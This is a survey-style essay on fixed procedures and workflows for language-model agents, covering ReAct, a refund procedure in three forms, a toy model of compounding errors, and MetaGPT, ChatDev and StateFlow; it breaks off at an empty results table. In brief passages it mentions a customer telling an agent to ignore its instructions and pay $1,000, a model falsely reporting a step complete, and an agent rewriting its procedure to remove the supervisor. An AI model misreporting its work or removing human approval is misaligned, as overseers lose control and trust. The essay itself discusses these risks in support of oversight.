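# Standard operating procedures and fixed workflows for language-model agents

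## What it means to give an agent a fixed procedure

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools and reading the results. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written list of steps, conditions and exceptions for a recurring task. Banks, clinics and help desks have long given SOPs to their staff, and since 2023 many developers have given them to agents. They write down the steps the model must take to handle a complaint or a customs form, instead of leaving it to work them out, and some also write software that keeps the model to those steps. An early example is MetaGPT, a 2023 framework that gives language models the roles and procedures of a software company. Fixed procedures are now ordinary commercial practice. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of the 20 deployed systems follow steps that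 people set in advance.

A fixed procedure appeals to any firm that has to answer for what its software does. But it is an awkward fit for an agent, since much of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to spell out the steps.

### The model, the tool call and the loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens, and the software converts them back into text. On its own, a model cannot look up an order or pay anyone, but it can write a tool call. This is a request in an agreed format that names a tool (a function another program offers, such as a database search) and the values to pass to it. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the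 function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle continues until the model writes an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

Codex resends the whole history on every round, so the prompt keeps growing. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. The model's attention is then divided between the instructions from the start of the job, including any written procedure, and a long list of tool results.

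*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its usual name. At each time *t*, an agent chooses an action *a_t* according to a policy π(*a_t* | *c_t*), where the context *c_t* is everything it has observed and done so far. *ReAct* expands the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", does not change the outside world, but it joins the context and so affects what the model does next. For example, the model writes that it needs the delivery date (reason), calls the order database (act), reads the returned record (observe), and starts again.

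"ReAct" tested a loop of written thoughts and actions on PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, with three Wikipedia actions: search, look up and finish. On the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, the model got 60.9 percent right with this loop, 58.9 percent when it acted without writing thoughts, and 56.3 percent when it reasoned without acting. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the loop scored 27.4 percent and reasoning alone scored 29.4. The researchers labelled 50 failed HotpotQA runs by hand and attributed 47 percent to reasoning errors, including runs where the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. PaLM is long obsolete, but the loop is still the core of agents like Codex.

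### Workflows, agents and the ground between

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, supplied the distinction that many developers now use. In a *workflow*, code that somebody wrote beforehand fixes the path along which models and tools run. In an *agent*, the model directs its own process and its own use of tools. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an essay of December 2024 by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, drew the line there and recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that call for consistency, and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. It also gave names to the common ways of arranging a workflow:

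- Prompt chaining: each model call works on the output of the one before, and code can check the result in between.
- Routing: a first call sorts the input and sends it down one of several specialised paths.
- Parallel calls: several calls work at once, either on separate parts of a task or on the same question, with a vote at the end.
- Checker loop (Anthropic's term is "evaluator-optimizer"): one call drafts, another criticises, and the draft goes round again until it passes.

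Anthropic's workflows also include a pattern in which a central model splits a task into subtasks and assigns them to other model calls. Because the central model decides on the subtasks as it runs, this pattern is partly agentic.

Other publishers define these terms differently. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a workflow is the job itself, whoever does it, and an agent is software that does the job with a high degree of independence. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) uses "workflow" for any executable arrangement of steps, including autonomous agents. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* distinguishes the two by what controls the next action at run time. A system is an open-ended agent if the model controls it, and a fixed workflow if software does so by following a sequence or graph set before the run.

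In real systems, code often decides some steps and the model decides others. Microsoft's developer documentation describes a spectrum from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything", on which developers can choose a point. LangChain, which makes a widely used agent framework, lists some of the points, such as letting a model choose between two paths or among many tools. The system in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) is near the code end. It assigns customs codes to goods in stages that follow the tariff, from chapter to heading to subheading, and the model may reflect and recover from errors only within a stage. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) presents a system for modelling debris flows that runs its simulation programs in a fixed order and uses agents to prepare the input and process the output. The reasoning is that an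 agent in charge of the whole process would have to rediscover the same sequence on every run and could get it wrong each time.

Systems also differ in when their steps become fixed. Yue and colleagues distinguish systems whose structure people set before deployment from systems that set it for each run, either before the run starts or while it is under way. For instance, a model can draft a plan for a particular case, and software can then execute that plan without deviation. The run then follows a fixed procedure that no person wrote or approved.

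### One refund procedure in three forms

Customer refunds turn up all over this literature, and not always at the same point on the scale. OpenAI lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent, because it involves judgement and exceptions, while Anthropic uses refund requests to illustrate routing. Suppose a shop has this procedure:

1. Find the order number and the reason for the refund in the customer's message.
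2. Look up the order.
3. Look up the refund policy for that product.
4. Decide whether the policy covers the case. If it does not, go to step 8.
5. Work out the amount.
6. If the amount is above $200, ask a supervisor to approve it. If the supervisor declines, go to step 8.
7. Pay the refund.
8. Tell the customer the outcome.

The easiest way to give an agent a procedure is to paste it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the customer's messages. OpenAI recommends starting from the company's existing documents, tying each step to a specific action or output, and adding branches for common surprises such as missing information. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) name the exact tool for each step and write the steps with the keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY, which engineers use in internet standards to separate requirements from recommendations.

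However strictly the SOP is worded, the model still picks the next step on every pass through the loop. It can look up the policy before the order without causing harm, but it can also make the harmful mistake of paying before asking the supervisor. The SOP is therefore an advisory procedure, meaning text that the model may or may not follow. The record consists of the conversation and whatever tool calls the harness logs. A reviewer can find the payment in such a log, but the log doesn't link calls to numbered steps. If the model never opened the policy, the reviewer has to notice that the call is missing.

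Schabert and Peters compare this with a second form, in which a server holds the steps. The agent reaches the server through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and outside tools. With this step-level delivery, the agent calls a tool named run_sop, receives only step 1, carries it out, and reports a structured result (a "step_output") before receiving step 2. In the shop's case, the model would look up the order without yet having received step 6, which brings in a supervisor. The procedure is enforced because the server controls the sequence of steps, but the model still determines how to do each step and when to report it done. The record is a series of step_output entries, which a refunds manager who knows nothing about machine learning can check against the procedure.

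This enforcement depends on accurate reports from the model. The server moves on when the model reports a step complete, so a model that falsely reported step 3 done would still get step 4. The server in this design also doesn't choose between branches. Schabert and Peters leave that to future work, so the model still has to decide whether the "if" condition in step 4 is met.

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system between the advisory and enforced forms. It translates an SOP into a small program and shows the model only the part it is working on. In banking tasks, that is about 570 characters at a time, out of a full text of roughly 10,000. The system doesn't block any actions, so the model could still pay at step 2, and the log would then show a payment out of turn. Yu and colleagues chose not to block actions because customers change their goals mid-conversation,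 evidence can arrive in several valid orders, and a conversation may not recover from a wrongly blocked action. The choice looks riskier for refunds, because the money has gone by the time anyone reads the log.

In the third form the SOP stops being text for the model to follow. A developer writes it as a program and calls the model only where the job requires reading or writing ordinary language:

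```
number, reason = model("Find the order number and reason", message)
order  = orders.look_up(number)
policy = policies.look_up(order.product)
outcome = "refused"
if model("Does the policy cover this?", policy, order, reason) == "yes":
    amount = order.price_paid - policy.fee
    if amount <= 200 or supervisor.approves(order, amount):
        payments.refund(order, amount)
        outcome = "refunded"
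send(model("Tell the customer the outcome", order, outcome))
```

Here code determines each next step, and the model has no access to the payment tool. OpenAI's guide describes a customer who tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Such a message might still mislead the model about whether the policy applies, but the program takes the amount from the order record and sends any refund over $200 to the supervisor. The code has four possible paths, two ending in a payment and two in a refusal, and an auditor could list them before any customer uses the program. The log can show which path ran and with which values, but not why the model answered "yes" at step 4, so this form is no more transparent than the others on that point.

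Developers can also draw the same program as a graph, with steps as nodes and permitted moves as edges. OpenAI objects that people must then define every branch and loop up front, which becomes cumbersome as a procedure grows. This is partly a competitor's opinion, since OpenAI publishes a toolkit built on the opposite approach, but developers who write the procedure in ordinary code also have to foresee its branches.

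A shop does not have to use one form for all eight steps. Hugging Face describes systems that script the simple refunds and pass the rest to an agent that talks to the customer. An otherwise open-ended agent can also have a single fixed checkpoint. OpenAI suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it changes data, whether the action can be reversed and how much money is involved, and using the rating to trigger a pause. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* notes that the guide calls for a person to take over for decisions such as large refunds. Under that plan, step 6 is enforced while the rest of the procedure is advisory, and for many businesses it may be the only step that needs to be enforced.

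### Procedures written by experts

Researchers in automated planning worked with a similar arrangement long before language models. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, experts write *methods*, each of which gives a task, the conditions under which the method applies, and the subtasks that accomplish it. The planner uses these methods to break tasks down until only directly executable actions remain. Nau, Au and colleagues (2011) remark in *SHOP2* that HTN methods generally describe the "standard operating procedures" people would normally use in a domain. They report that planners with such knowledge quickly solved problems orders of magnitude more complicated than planners that knew only the basic actions could typically solve. However, the team behind SHOP2's predecessor made mistakes in two of the domain descriptions it wrote by hand for a planning competition in 2000, and the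 judges disqualified the planner from those domains. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) adds that encoding such knowledge takes substantial time. An HTN planner also differs from a language-model workflow in that it tests its conditions by logic and can back up and try another method before anything happens in the world. A language-model workflow often judges its conditions by reading prose, and it may act as it goes, so it may not be able to undo a step such as issuing a refund.

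The evidence on language-model agents has to show whether a fixed procedure makes more runs end correctly and lets somebody check afterwards that the prescribed steps took place. It also has to show what the procedure prevents an agent from doing. The refund program above has no step for a customer who has lost the order number, received someone else's parcel, or would happily take an exchange. An open-ended agent might handle all of these cases well, but it might also pay out $900 without asking the supervisor.

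## Theoretical arguments for and against fixing the steps

Much of the case for fixing an agent's steps starts from the way errors compound. If a model gets each of the eight refund steps right 95 percent of the time, and a single mistake spoils the refund, it gets only about 66 percent of refunds right.

### Errors that compound

Suppose that a job takes *n* steps, that a model gets each one right with the same probability *p*, that success at one step has no bearing on the next, and that nobody repairs a mistake. The chance of a faultless run is then *p^n*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula round to find the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with a success rate of *s*:

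*H* ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With *s* at one half, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time can complete about 69 steps, and one that does so 99.9 percent of the time can complete about 693. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore make much longer tasks possible. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that a small error rate per step makes agents that are reliable on short tasks almost certain to fail on long ones.

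The formula applies to any series of steps, whoever chose them, so it doesn't favour workflows by itself. The argument for workflows also needs the premise that fixing the steps makes each one more reliable, and this is its weakest part. A fixed path removes the risk that the model will choose the wrong next step, but the model can still make mistakes within a step.

Sinha and colleagues tested how reliably models carry out a plan when they are given all of it. Each model had a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, and on every turn it received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Models that reason before answering did far better. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 of these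 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

The same experiment gives workflows some indirect support. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models became less accurate on later turns. A workflow can start each step with a fresh prompt that contains only checked values, which keeps earlier mistakes out of the context. But the reasoning models of 2025 did not show this effect, so the benefit may be small now.

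*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) examined whether agents fail because they choose a bad path, using 515 cases where the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task. The runs came from 22 models, the best of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in most of the successful runs and measured each run's overlap with that list on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed ones. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

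Lee concludes that drifting off the common path causes failure. However, good and bad runs differed only in the second half, which would also happen if runs went wrong for some other reason and the model then tried unusual tools. The list also doesn't account for the order of calls, so it can't show that a fixed sequence would have helped.

### Checks between steps

A fixed workflow has known points between steps where code can test a result before the next step begins. The argument for such checks depends on three assumptions: a mistake is visible in the output of the step where it occurs, the check detects it, and a second attempt produces a better result.

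Agents left to themselves often fail to notice their mistakes or recover from them. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. After a first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5 percent of runs, and in 38.5 percent it never noticed the mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. A check that read the record could have found evidence of many of these errors.

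*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides work into the smallest possible steps. Its method requires that, at every step, a correct answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. Asking the model again doesn't help when its most likely answer is wrong.

This argument assumes that the check recognises the mistake, which is doubtful. In the refund procedure, code can easily confirm that an order number exists and that the refund does not exceed the price. It cannot so easily decide whether the policy covers a torn jacket, so that check will probably be another model. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best scores were 26.8 percent on software tasks and 32.3 percent on computer-use tasks. Searching a whole run is harder than comparing one output with one rule, so a workflow's checks should do better. A small model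 they trained for the task also beat all six.

In 56 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so returning to an earlier state and retrying would have repeated it. Some steps are also unsafe to repeat, since the shop could pay a customer twice. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53 percent of trials.

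### Review before the run

A compliance officer or a program can read a fixed workflow's path before it runs, whereas an open-ended agent's path is known only after the agent has taken it. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) sets out what a program could check in a system developed at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Each step in this system declares which data fields it reads and writes, and performs at most one outside operation, such as a database query or a model call. A compiler then rejects any procedure where a step reads a field that nothing has produced. If somebody deleted step 3 of the refund procedure, the compiler would reject the procedure because step 4 needs a policy that nothing has looked up. The compiler can also reject procedures that call themselves, find branches that can never run, and require limits on time and cost.

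All this is useful to a bank, but the argument depends on being able to check in advance for the things that go wrong. A compiler can establish that step 4 receives a policy and returns "yes" or "no", but not that the model will read the policy correctly. A reviewer is also unlikely to spot a missing branch unless they happen to think of the case it should have covered.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

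The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a more general argument against relying on written plans while studying a photocopier with a computerised help system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from the Pacific island of Truk sets off towards an objective and responds to the wind, waves and stars as they change. He can point to his objective at any moment but can't describe his course.

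Suchman argues that all action is essentially of the Trukese kind. People use plans to think about an action beforehand and to account for it afterwards, but the plan doesn't determine what they do. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it. An instruction likewise leaves out whatever the person following it can find out on the spot.

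Writing down more detail may not make a procedure complete. Suchman describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked his students to report a short conversation along with everything the speakers had understood by it. The more precision he demanded, the longer the task became, because every explanation needed explaining, and the students eventually gave up.

Working to rule makes the same point from the shop floor. Employees in a dispute do exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more, and the work slows down or stops. If following the rules to the letter amounts to industrial action, the staff must ordinarily be adding a good deal that the rules omit. (They also have every reason to pick the least helpful reading of each rule, so this is a test of the rulebook under hostile conditions.)

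This argument against fixed workflows rests on three premises: circumstances vary without end, a workflow's author can write only so many branches, and software that follows the branches has nothing else to go on. The third is less true than it was in 1985, because a model inside a workflow step can read a complaint, which the photocopier could not, and can interpret wording that no author expected. But the model is still limited to the branches the author wrote.

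The weakest point in Suchman's argument is its unstated assumption that unforeseen cases are common enough to matter. Suchman gives no rate, and the theory doesn't imply one. A shop might find that five situations account for 99 of every 100 refund requests. How much the argument matters to a firm depends on case coverage, the share of incoming cases that the procedure's branches fit, which the firm can estimate only by looking at its own cases.

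In *Can standard operating procedures be motivating?*, de Treville, Antonakis and Edelson (2005) accept that required procedures can improve output in repetitive manufacturing. They argue that the effect on workers' motivation and creativity depends on whether the documents are accurate and whether employees help to develop them. It is unclear what motivation would mean for a language model, but accuracy and employee involvement still matter because the people who handle refunds, for example, know the exceptions, and a procedure written without them will probably cover fewer cases.

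The literature suggests that procedures can both hinder and support initiative. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Performance Variability Dilemma* warns that "copy exactly" rules make it much harder for workers to use their judgement on problems that need a new approach. But *Following the rules to drive innovation*, which draws on field data from 119 teams and an experiment with 81, argues that standard procedures save resources that teams can spend on carrying out new ideas, provided the organisation rewards innovation.

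### Seeing the whole procedure

Enforcement can also cause trouble in cases that the procedure does cover. Suppose the model is working out the amount at step 5 when it notices that the order belongs to another customer with the same name. The mistake happened at step 1, but the refund program has no way to return to that step. With step-level delivery, the model might also promise the money before it receives step 6 and learns about the supervisor. Experiments have measured such losses on procedures with many branches.

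Early mistakes that surface late seem to be common. In the runs that Wang and colleagues traced step by step, the error typically occurred about 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was two thirds of the run. Repeating the current step does not fix an error made that much earlier.

But the objection applies only if enforcing the steps means hiding later steps and forbidding a return to earlier ones. A harness can show the model the whole SOP and still control the order of actions. A developer can also add a route from step 5 back to step 1, much as HTN planners back up and try another method. However, someone has to foresee the need for each route, and each one adds another path to review. An agent that could rewrite the procedure wouldn't need anyone to foresee these routes, but it could also remove the supervisor.

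### A toy model

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. Its numbers are invented. An open-ended agent completes a job of *n* steps with probability

*p^n*

A fixed workflow completes it with probability

*C*(*p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*)*^n*

where *C* is case coverage and *c* is the share of failed steps that the checks catch. Each caught failure gets one retry, which succeeds with probability *p*. Cases outside the procedure always fail. With ten steps, *C* = 0.92 and *c* = 0.8, the results are:

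| Chance of getting a step right (*p*) | Open-ended agent | Fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

At *p* = 0.95 the workflow performs much better than the agent. The two perform equally just below *p* = 0.99, and above that point the agent does better, because the workflow's success rate cannot exceed its coverage of 0.92 however much the model improves.

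A workflow step succeeds with probability *p*(1 + *c*(1 − *p*)), so the workflow is ahead as long as *C*(1 + *c*(1 − *p*))*^n* is greater than 1. Longer jobs favour the workflow, which stays ahead until *p* reaches about 0.995 when there are 20 steps. If coverage is poor, the agent overtakes it at a lower *p*, about 0.972 with ten steps and *C* = 0.80.

The model gives every failure the same weight, but a shop would not. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund is annoyed but can complain, whereas the shop may never recover $900 that it paid out wrongly.

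### Relaxing the assumptions

The model unfairly disadvantages the agent by allowing it no retries. Suppose the agent catches a share *d* of its failed steps and retries each once. At *p* = 0.95, it matches the workflow when *d* is about 0.63. If *d* equals *c*, the workflow does worse at every value of *p*, because its limited coverage is the only remaining difference.

The workflow's advantage therefore depends on catching more mistakes than the agent would. The 30.5 percent recovery rate that Rahman and colleagues found is not a measure of *d*, but it suggests that *d* is below 0.63 for many agents. With *d* at 0.3, the agent in the toy model succeeds 69 percent of the time. But developers can add checks without fixing the steps. For example, a payment tool that refuses any refund above the purchase price works just as well with an open-ended agent. Rahman and colleagues also found that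 recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment, not on the agent harness.

The assumption that errors are independent fits the data poorly. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of dependent requests to web services. They measured how often each model passed the individual subtasks and multiplied those rates to predict its success on whole chains. For chains of 20 subtasks, the predicted success rate was 41 percent and the actual rate was 74 percent, excluding two groups of chains with versions that no model could pass. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which didn't recheck every intermediate result. The other likely reason, according to Wan and colleagues, is that a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones.

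If half the cases in the toy model are easy, with *p* = 1, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.90, the average is still 0.95. But the agent now completes 67 percent of jobs instead of 60, because its errors are concentrated in the hard cases. The workflow completes 81 percent, so its lead shrinks from 22 percentage points to 13.

Errors also cluster within a run. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This can make the workflow's retries less effective, since a model that has misread a policy once may well misread it again. If a retry works only half the time, the workflow's success rate at *p* = 0.95 falls from 0.82 to 0.68.

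*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task research, accordingly treats independent compounding as a useful baseline, not an established law. It finds that runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course, and that nobody can yet predict which. Wang and colleagues offer a model closer to this pattern, in which a run is clean, contaminated or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently. About 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 60 percent if they have a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step. These numbers are illustrative too, but they suggest that the rate of recovery deserves as much attention as the rate of error.

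The toy model understates what a workflow can achieve, because it assumes that every unforeseen case fails. A workflow can pass such cases to a person. If it recognises all of them and the person gets 95 percent right, overall success at *p* = 0.95 rises from 0.82 to 0.89, and the ceiling rises from 0.92 to almost 1. The person then has to handle eight cases in every hundred. If an open-ended agent handles them instead, overall success at *p* = 0.95 is 0.86. Under the model's original assumptions, a workflow combined with an agent in this way succeeds more often than the agent alone at every value of *p* below 1.

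Handing unforeseen cases to a person depends on the software detecting them. A complaint from a customer who received someone else's parcel may look like an ordinary refund request, and the program will handle it as one. If the workflow detects only half of the unforeseen cases, handing that half to a person brings success to 0.85 and the ceiling to about 0.96.

### The bitter lesson

In the toy model, a helpful procedure eventually becomes a handicap as language models improve. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a similar argument about the history of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers have often built their own knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term but eventually stops helping and even holds back further progress. The breakthrough, he says, then comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation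 for search and learning.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997.

Applied to agents, the argument is that an SOP written around a model's weaknesses will stop being useful as those weaknesses disappear, and companies have reported that assumptions built into agent harnesses became outdated. The argument assumes that search and learning can replace the steps of a procedure, but this is true of only some steps. "Find the order number before you read the policy" is advice on how to work, and a better model may not need it. But the requirement that a supervisor approve refunds over $200 is the shop's decision about who may spend its money, so a model can't find a better answer by thinking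 harder.

Sutton was writing about research programmes over decades, and he grants that built-in knowledge helps at first. A firm that needs refunds to work this year can take the short-term gain and delete the procedure later, though it may forget to. Sutton's own examples also keep some structure that people built in, since he notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. The economist Brad DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), accepts that general methods with more computation keep winning, but asks where the set of problems they suit ends.

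One experiment suggests that required steps don't always narrow what an agent tries. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.4, to choose training data for another model and improve the choice over repeated rounds. When free to choose their own approach, the agents mostly adjusted what they already had. In one ten-round session with Claude Code, only two rounds tried a new kind of strategy. Optional strategy guides and research papers didn't change this. When the instructions required each round to cite, implement and adapt an earlier method, the agents explored more widely, and one produced a selection policy that beat strong published methods with a tenth of the data. However, the required steps still let the agent choose the method, which makes them a much looser procedure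 than the refund program.

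## Frameworks built on written procedures, and their authors' tests

The toy model cannot show how much a written procedure helps a real language model. Researchers who built frameworks around procedures made the first measurements, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their scores are out of date, but the experiments still help to show which parts of a procedure improve performance, and newer systems reuse many of the same mechanisms.

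### MetaGPT

MetaGPT turns a short request for a program into a series of jobs in a simulated software company. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, gave a language model five roles, each with its own goal, constraints and tools. Each role must hand on its work in a set form:

- Product manager: a requirements document with user stories and a list of requirements.
- Architect: a list of files, the data structures and interfaces, and a diagram of how the parts call one another.
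- Project manager: a division of the design into tasks.
- Engineer: the code.
- Quality engineer: test cases for the code.

In earlier systems, agents in different roles exchanged messages freely. Hong and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, where a message changes as it passes along a line of people. They also worry about idle chatter. For example, an architect might ask whether the product manager has had lunch.

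MetaGPT's roles instead publish their documents in a shared message pool, and each role subscribes to the kinds of document it needs. A role starts only when everything it depends on is in the pool, so the architect can't begin before the requirements exist. Software therefore enforces the order in which the roles work, while the model chooses its own actions within each role.

In the first versions, a model reviewed the code by reading it and overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues then added execution feedback, in which the engineer writes unit tests, runs them, and corrects the code, with up to three retries. With GPT-4, the complete system solved 85.9 percent of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval and 87.7 percent of the 427 in MBPP at the first attempt. Execution feedback accounted for 4.2 percentage points of the HumanEval score and 5.4 of the MBPP score.

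Hong and colleagues also compared MetaGPT with ChatDev, a rival framework, on seven software projects drawn at random from a set of 70. People rated how well each program ran, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (flawlessly). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. MetaGPT's programs needed an average of 0.83 manual corrections, compared with 2.5 for ChatDev's. Without feedback from running the code, MetaGPT still scored 3.67, but its programs needed 2.25 corrections. Most of the reduction in corrections therefore came from running the code, which an open-ended agent can also do.

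The main evidence for the roles is an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system and measures what changes. An engineer working alone scored 1.0 and needed 10 corrections per program. Adding a product manager raised the score to 2.0, and adding an architect raised it to 2.5. With a project manager as well, the four roles scored 4.0 and needed 2.5 corrections per program. The cost rose from $0.92 for the engineer alone to $1.39 for all four.

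This ablation used only two tasks, so one broken program could have lowered an average by as much as 1.5 points. Each extra role also added model calls and written planning.

### ChatDev

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also simulates a software company, but organises it as a fixed chain of two-agent conversations for design, writing code, completing it, reviewing it and testing it. In each conversation, one agent gives instructions and the other proposes solutions. During review, for example, a reviewer instructs a programmer. A conversation ends after ten rounds, or sooner if two successive revisions leave the code unchanged.

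Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase, so later agents don't have to read the whole discussion. The agent that proposes solutions can ask for details before it answers, such as the exact name of a missing software library. Qian and colleagues designed this exchange to reduce invented or incomplete code.

Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev with GPT-3.5 on their own collection of 1,200 software requests. About 88 percent of its programs ran, compared with 41 percent of MetaGPT's, and human judges preferred ChatDev's program in 88 percent of comparisons. Each team found its own system well ahead of the other's, but they used different tasks and measures, and neither checked its software projects against an independent set of tests. Qian and colleagues counted a program as complete if it contained no placeholder code, and judged how well it matched the request by comparing numerical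 representations of the request and the code, so a program could do well on both measures without doing what the user wanted.

ChatDev's ablation is more useful than the ranking. Deleting the role descriptions from the prompts caused the largest loss, lowering the share of programs that ran from 88 to 58 percent. One description told the programmer to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the model wrote command-line programs. The descriptions were advisory text, and Qian and colleagues kept the fixed chain in place when removing them.

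Stopping the chain early also made the programs worse overall, though the later phases had mixed effects. Between the end of code completion and the end of testing, the share of programs that ran rose from 74 to 88 percent, but the share without placeholders fell from 62.5 to 56 percent. *Think-on-Process* (2024) credits the chain with giving users a clear view of each task for later inspection, but proposes generating a process for each project instead of using the same one for all.

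### How role-based systems fail

The best-known independent study of these systems is by Cemri and colleagues (2025). *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they analysed more than 1,600 run records from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. They sorted 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the system's design, such as unclear roles; breakdowns between agents; and missing or inadequate checks. MetaGPT's documents and ChatDev's reviews are meant to prevent such problems, so these findings show that assigning a job to a role doesn't ensure that the model does it well.

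According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models will not fix every failure, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly structured organisation. Restructuring may not be enough either. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same research, covering five frameworks and 150 tasks, in which clearer role definitions and changes to the orchestration did not solve the problem.

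Better models do seem to help, though. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to an agent that carries out investigations. Of the three models compared, Gemini-3-Flash had consistently fewer failures and diagnosed problems more accurately. Failures of checking strongly predicted that the whole task would fail.

A procedure can also introduce its own failures. AgentVerse, another multi-agent framework, begins by asking a model to list a set number of agents in a particular format. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse's errors with Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model even then. Formatting problems caused 57 percent of the failures on a mathematics benchmark and 53 percent on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In those runs the system never produced a final answer. Current models handle formats much better, but the finding suggests that extra handovers can add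 failures as well as prevent them.

Failed runs may look normal, which is the more serious difficulty for human oversight. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that multi-agent runs often finish with a wrong result and no error signal, and that models acting as judges can disagree about the cause. A log that marks every role's job as complete is therefore weak evidence that the jobs were done well. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that several causes can interact in one failure, and warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system appear trustworthy.

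### StateFlow

StateFlow does without the simulated company. It represents a task as a finite-state machine, a control system that is always in one of a set number of states and moves between them by rule. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, define the machine as

⟨*S*, *s*₀, *F*, *δ*, *Γ*, *Ω*⟩

Here *S* is the set of states, *s*₀ is the initial state, and *F* contains the final states. *Γ* is the set of possible messages, and *Ω* contains the functions that produce them. When the machine enters a state, the software runs that state's functions in order. Each one reads the history so far, *Γ**, and adds a message, which may be a fixed prompt, a model's reply or a tool's result. The transition function then selects the next state from the current state and the history:

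*δ*: *S* × *Γ** → *S*

The machine can make this choice by simple text matching. For instance, if a database returns a message containing "Error", the machine moves to a state for handling errors. When the text is too varied for matching, a model can choose the next state.

One test asked models to answer questions by querying a database. Wu and colleagues studied the worked examples in the benchmark's existing ReAct prompt. One example began by querying a table that did not exist, so they designed a procedure that first lists the tables, then inspects them, writes a query and verifies the answer. They also rewrote the ReAct prompt to follow this order, which gave them an advisory version to compare with the state machine. The results cover 1,034 tasks:

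| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo: solved | GPT-3.5 Turbo: cost | GPT-4 Turbo: solved | GPT-4 Turbo: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
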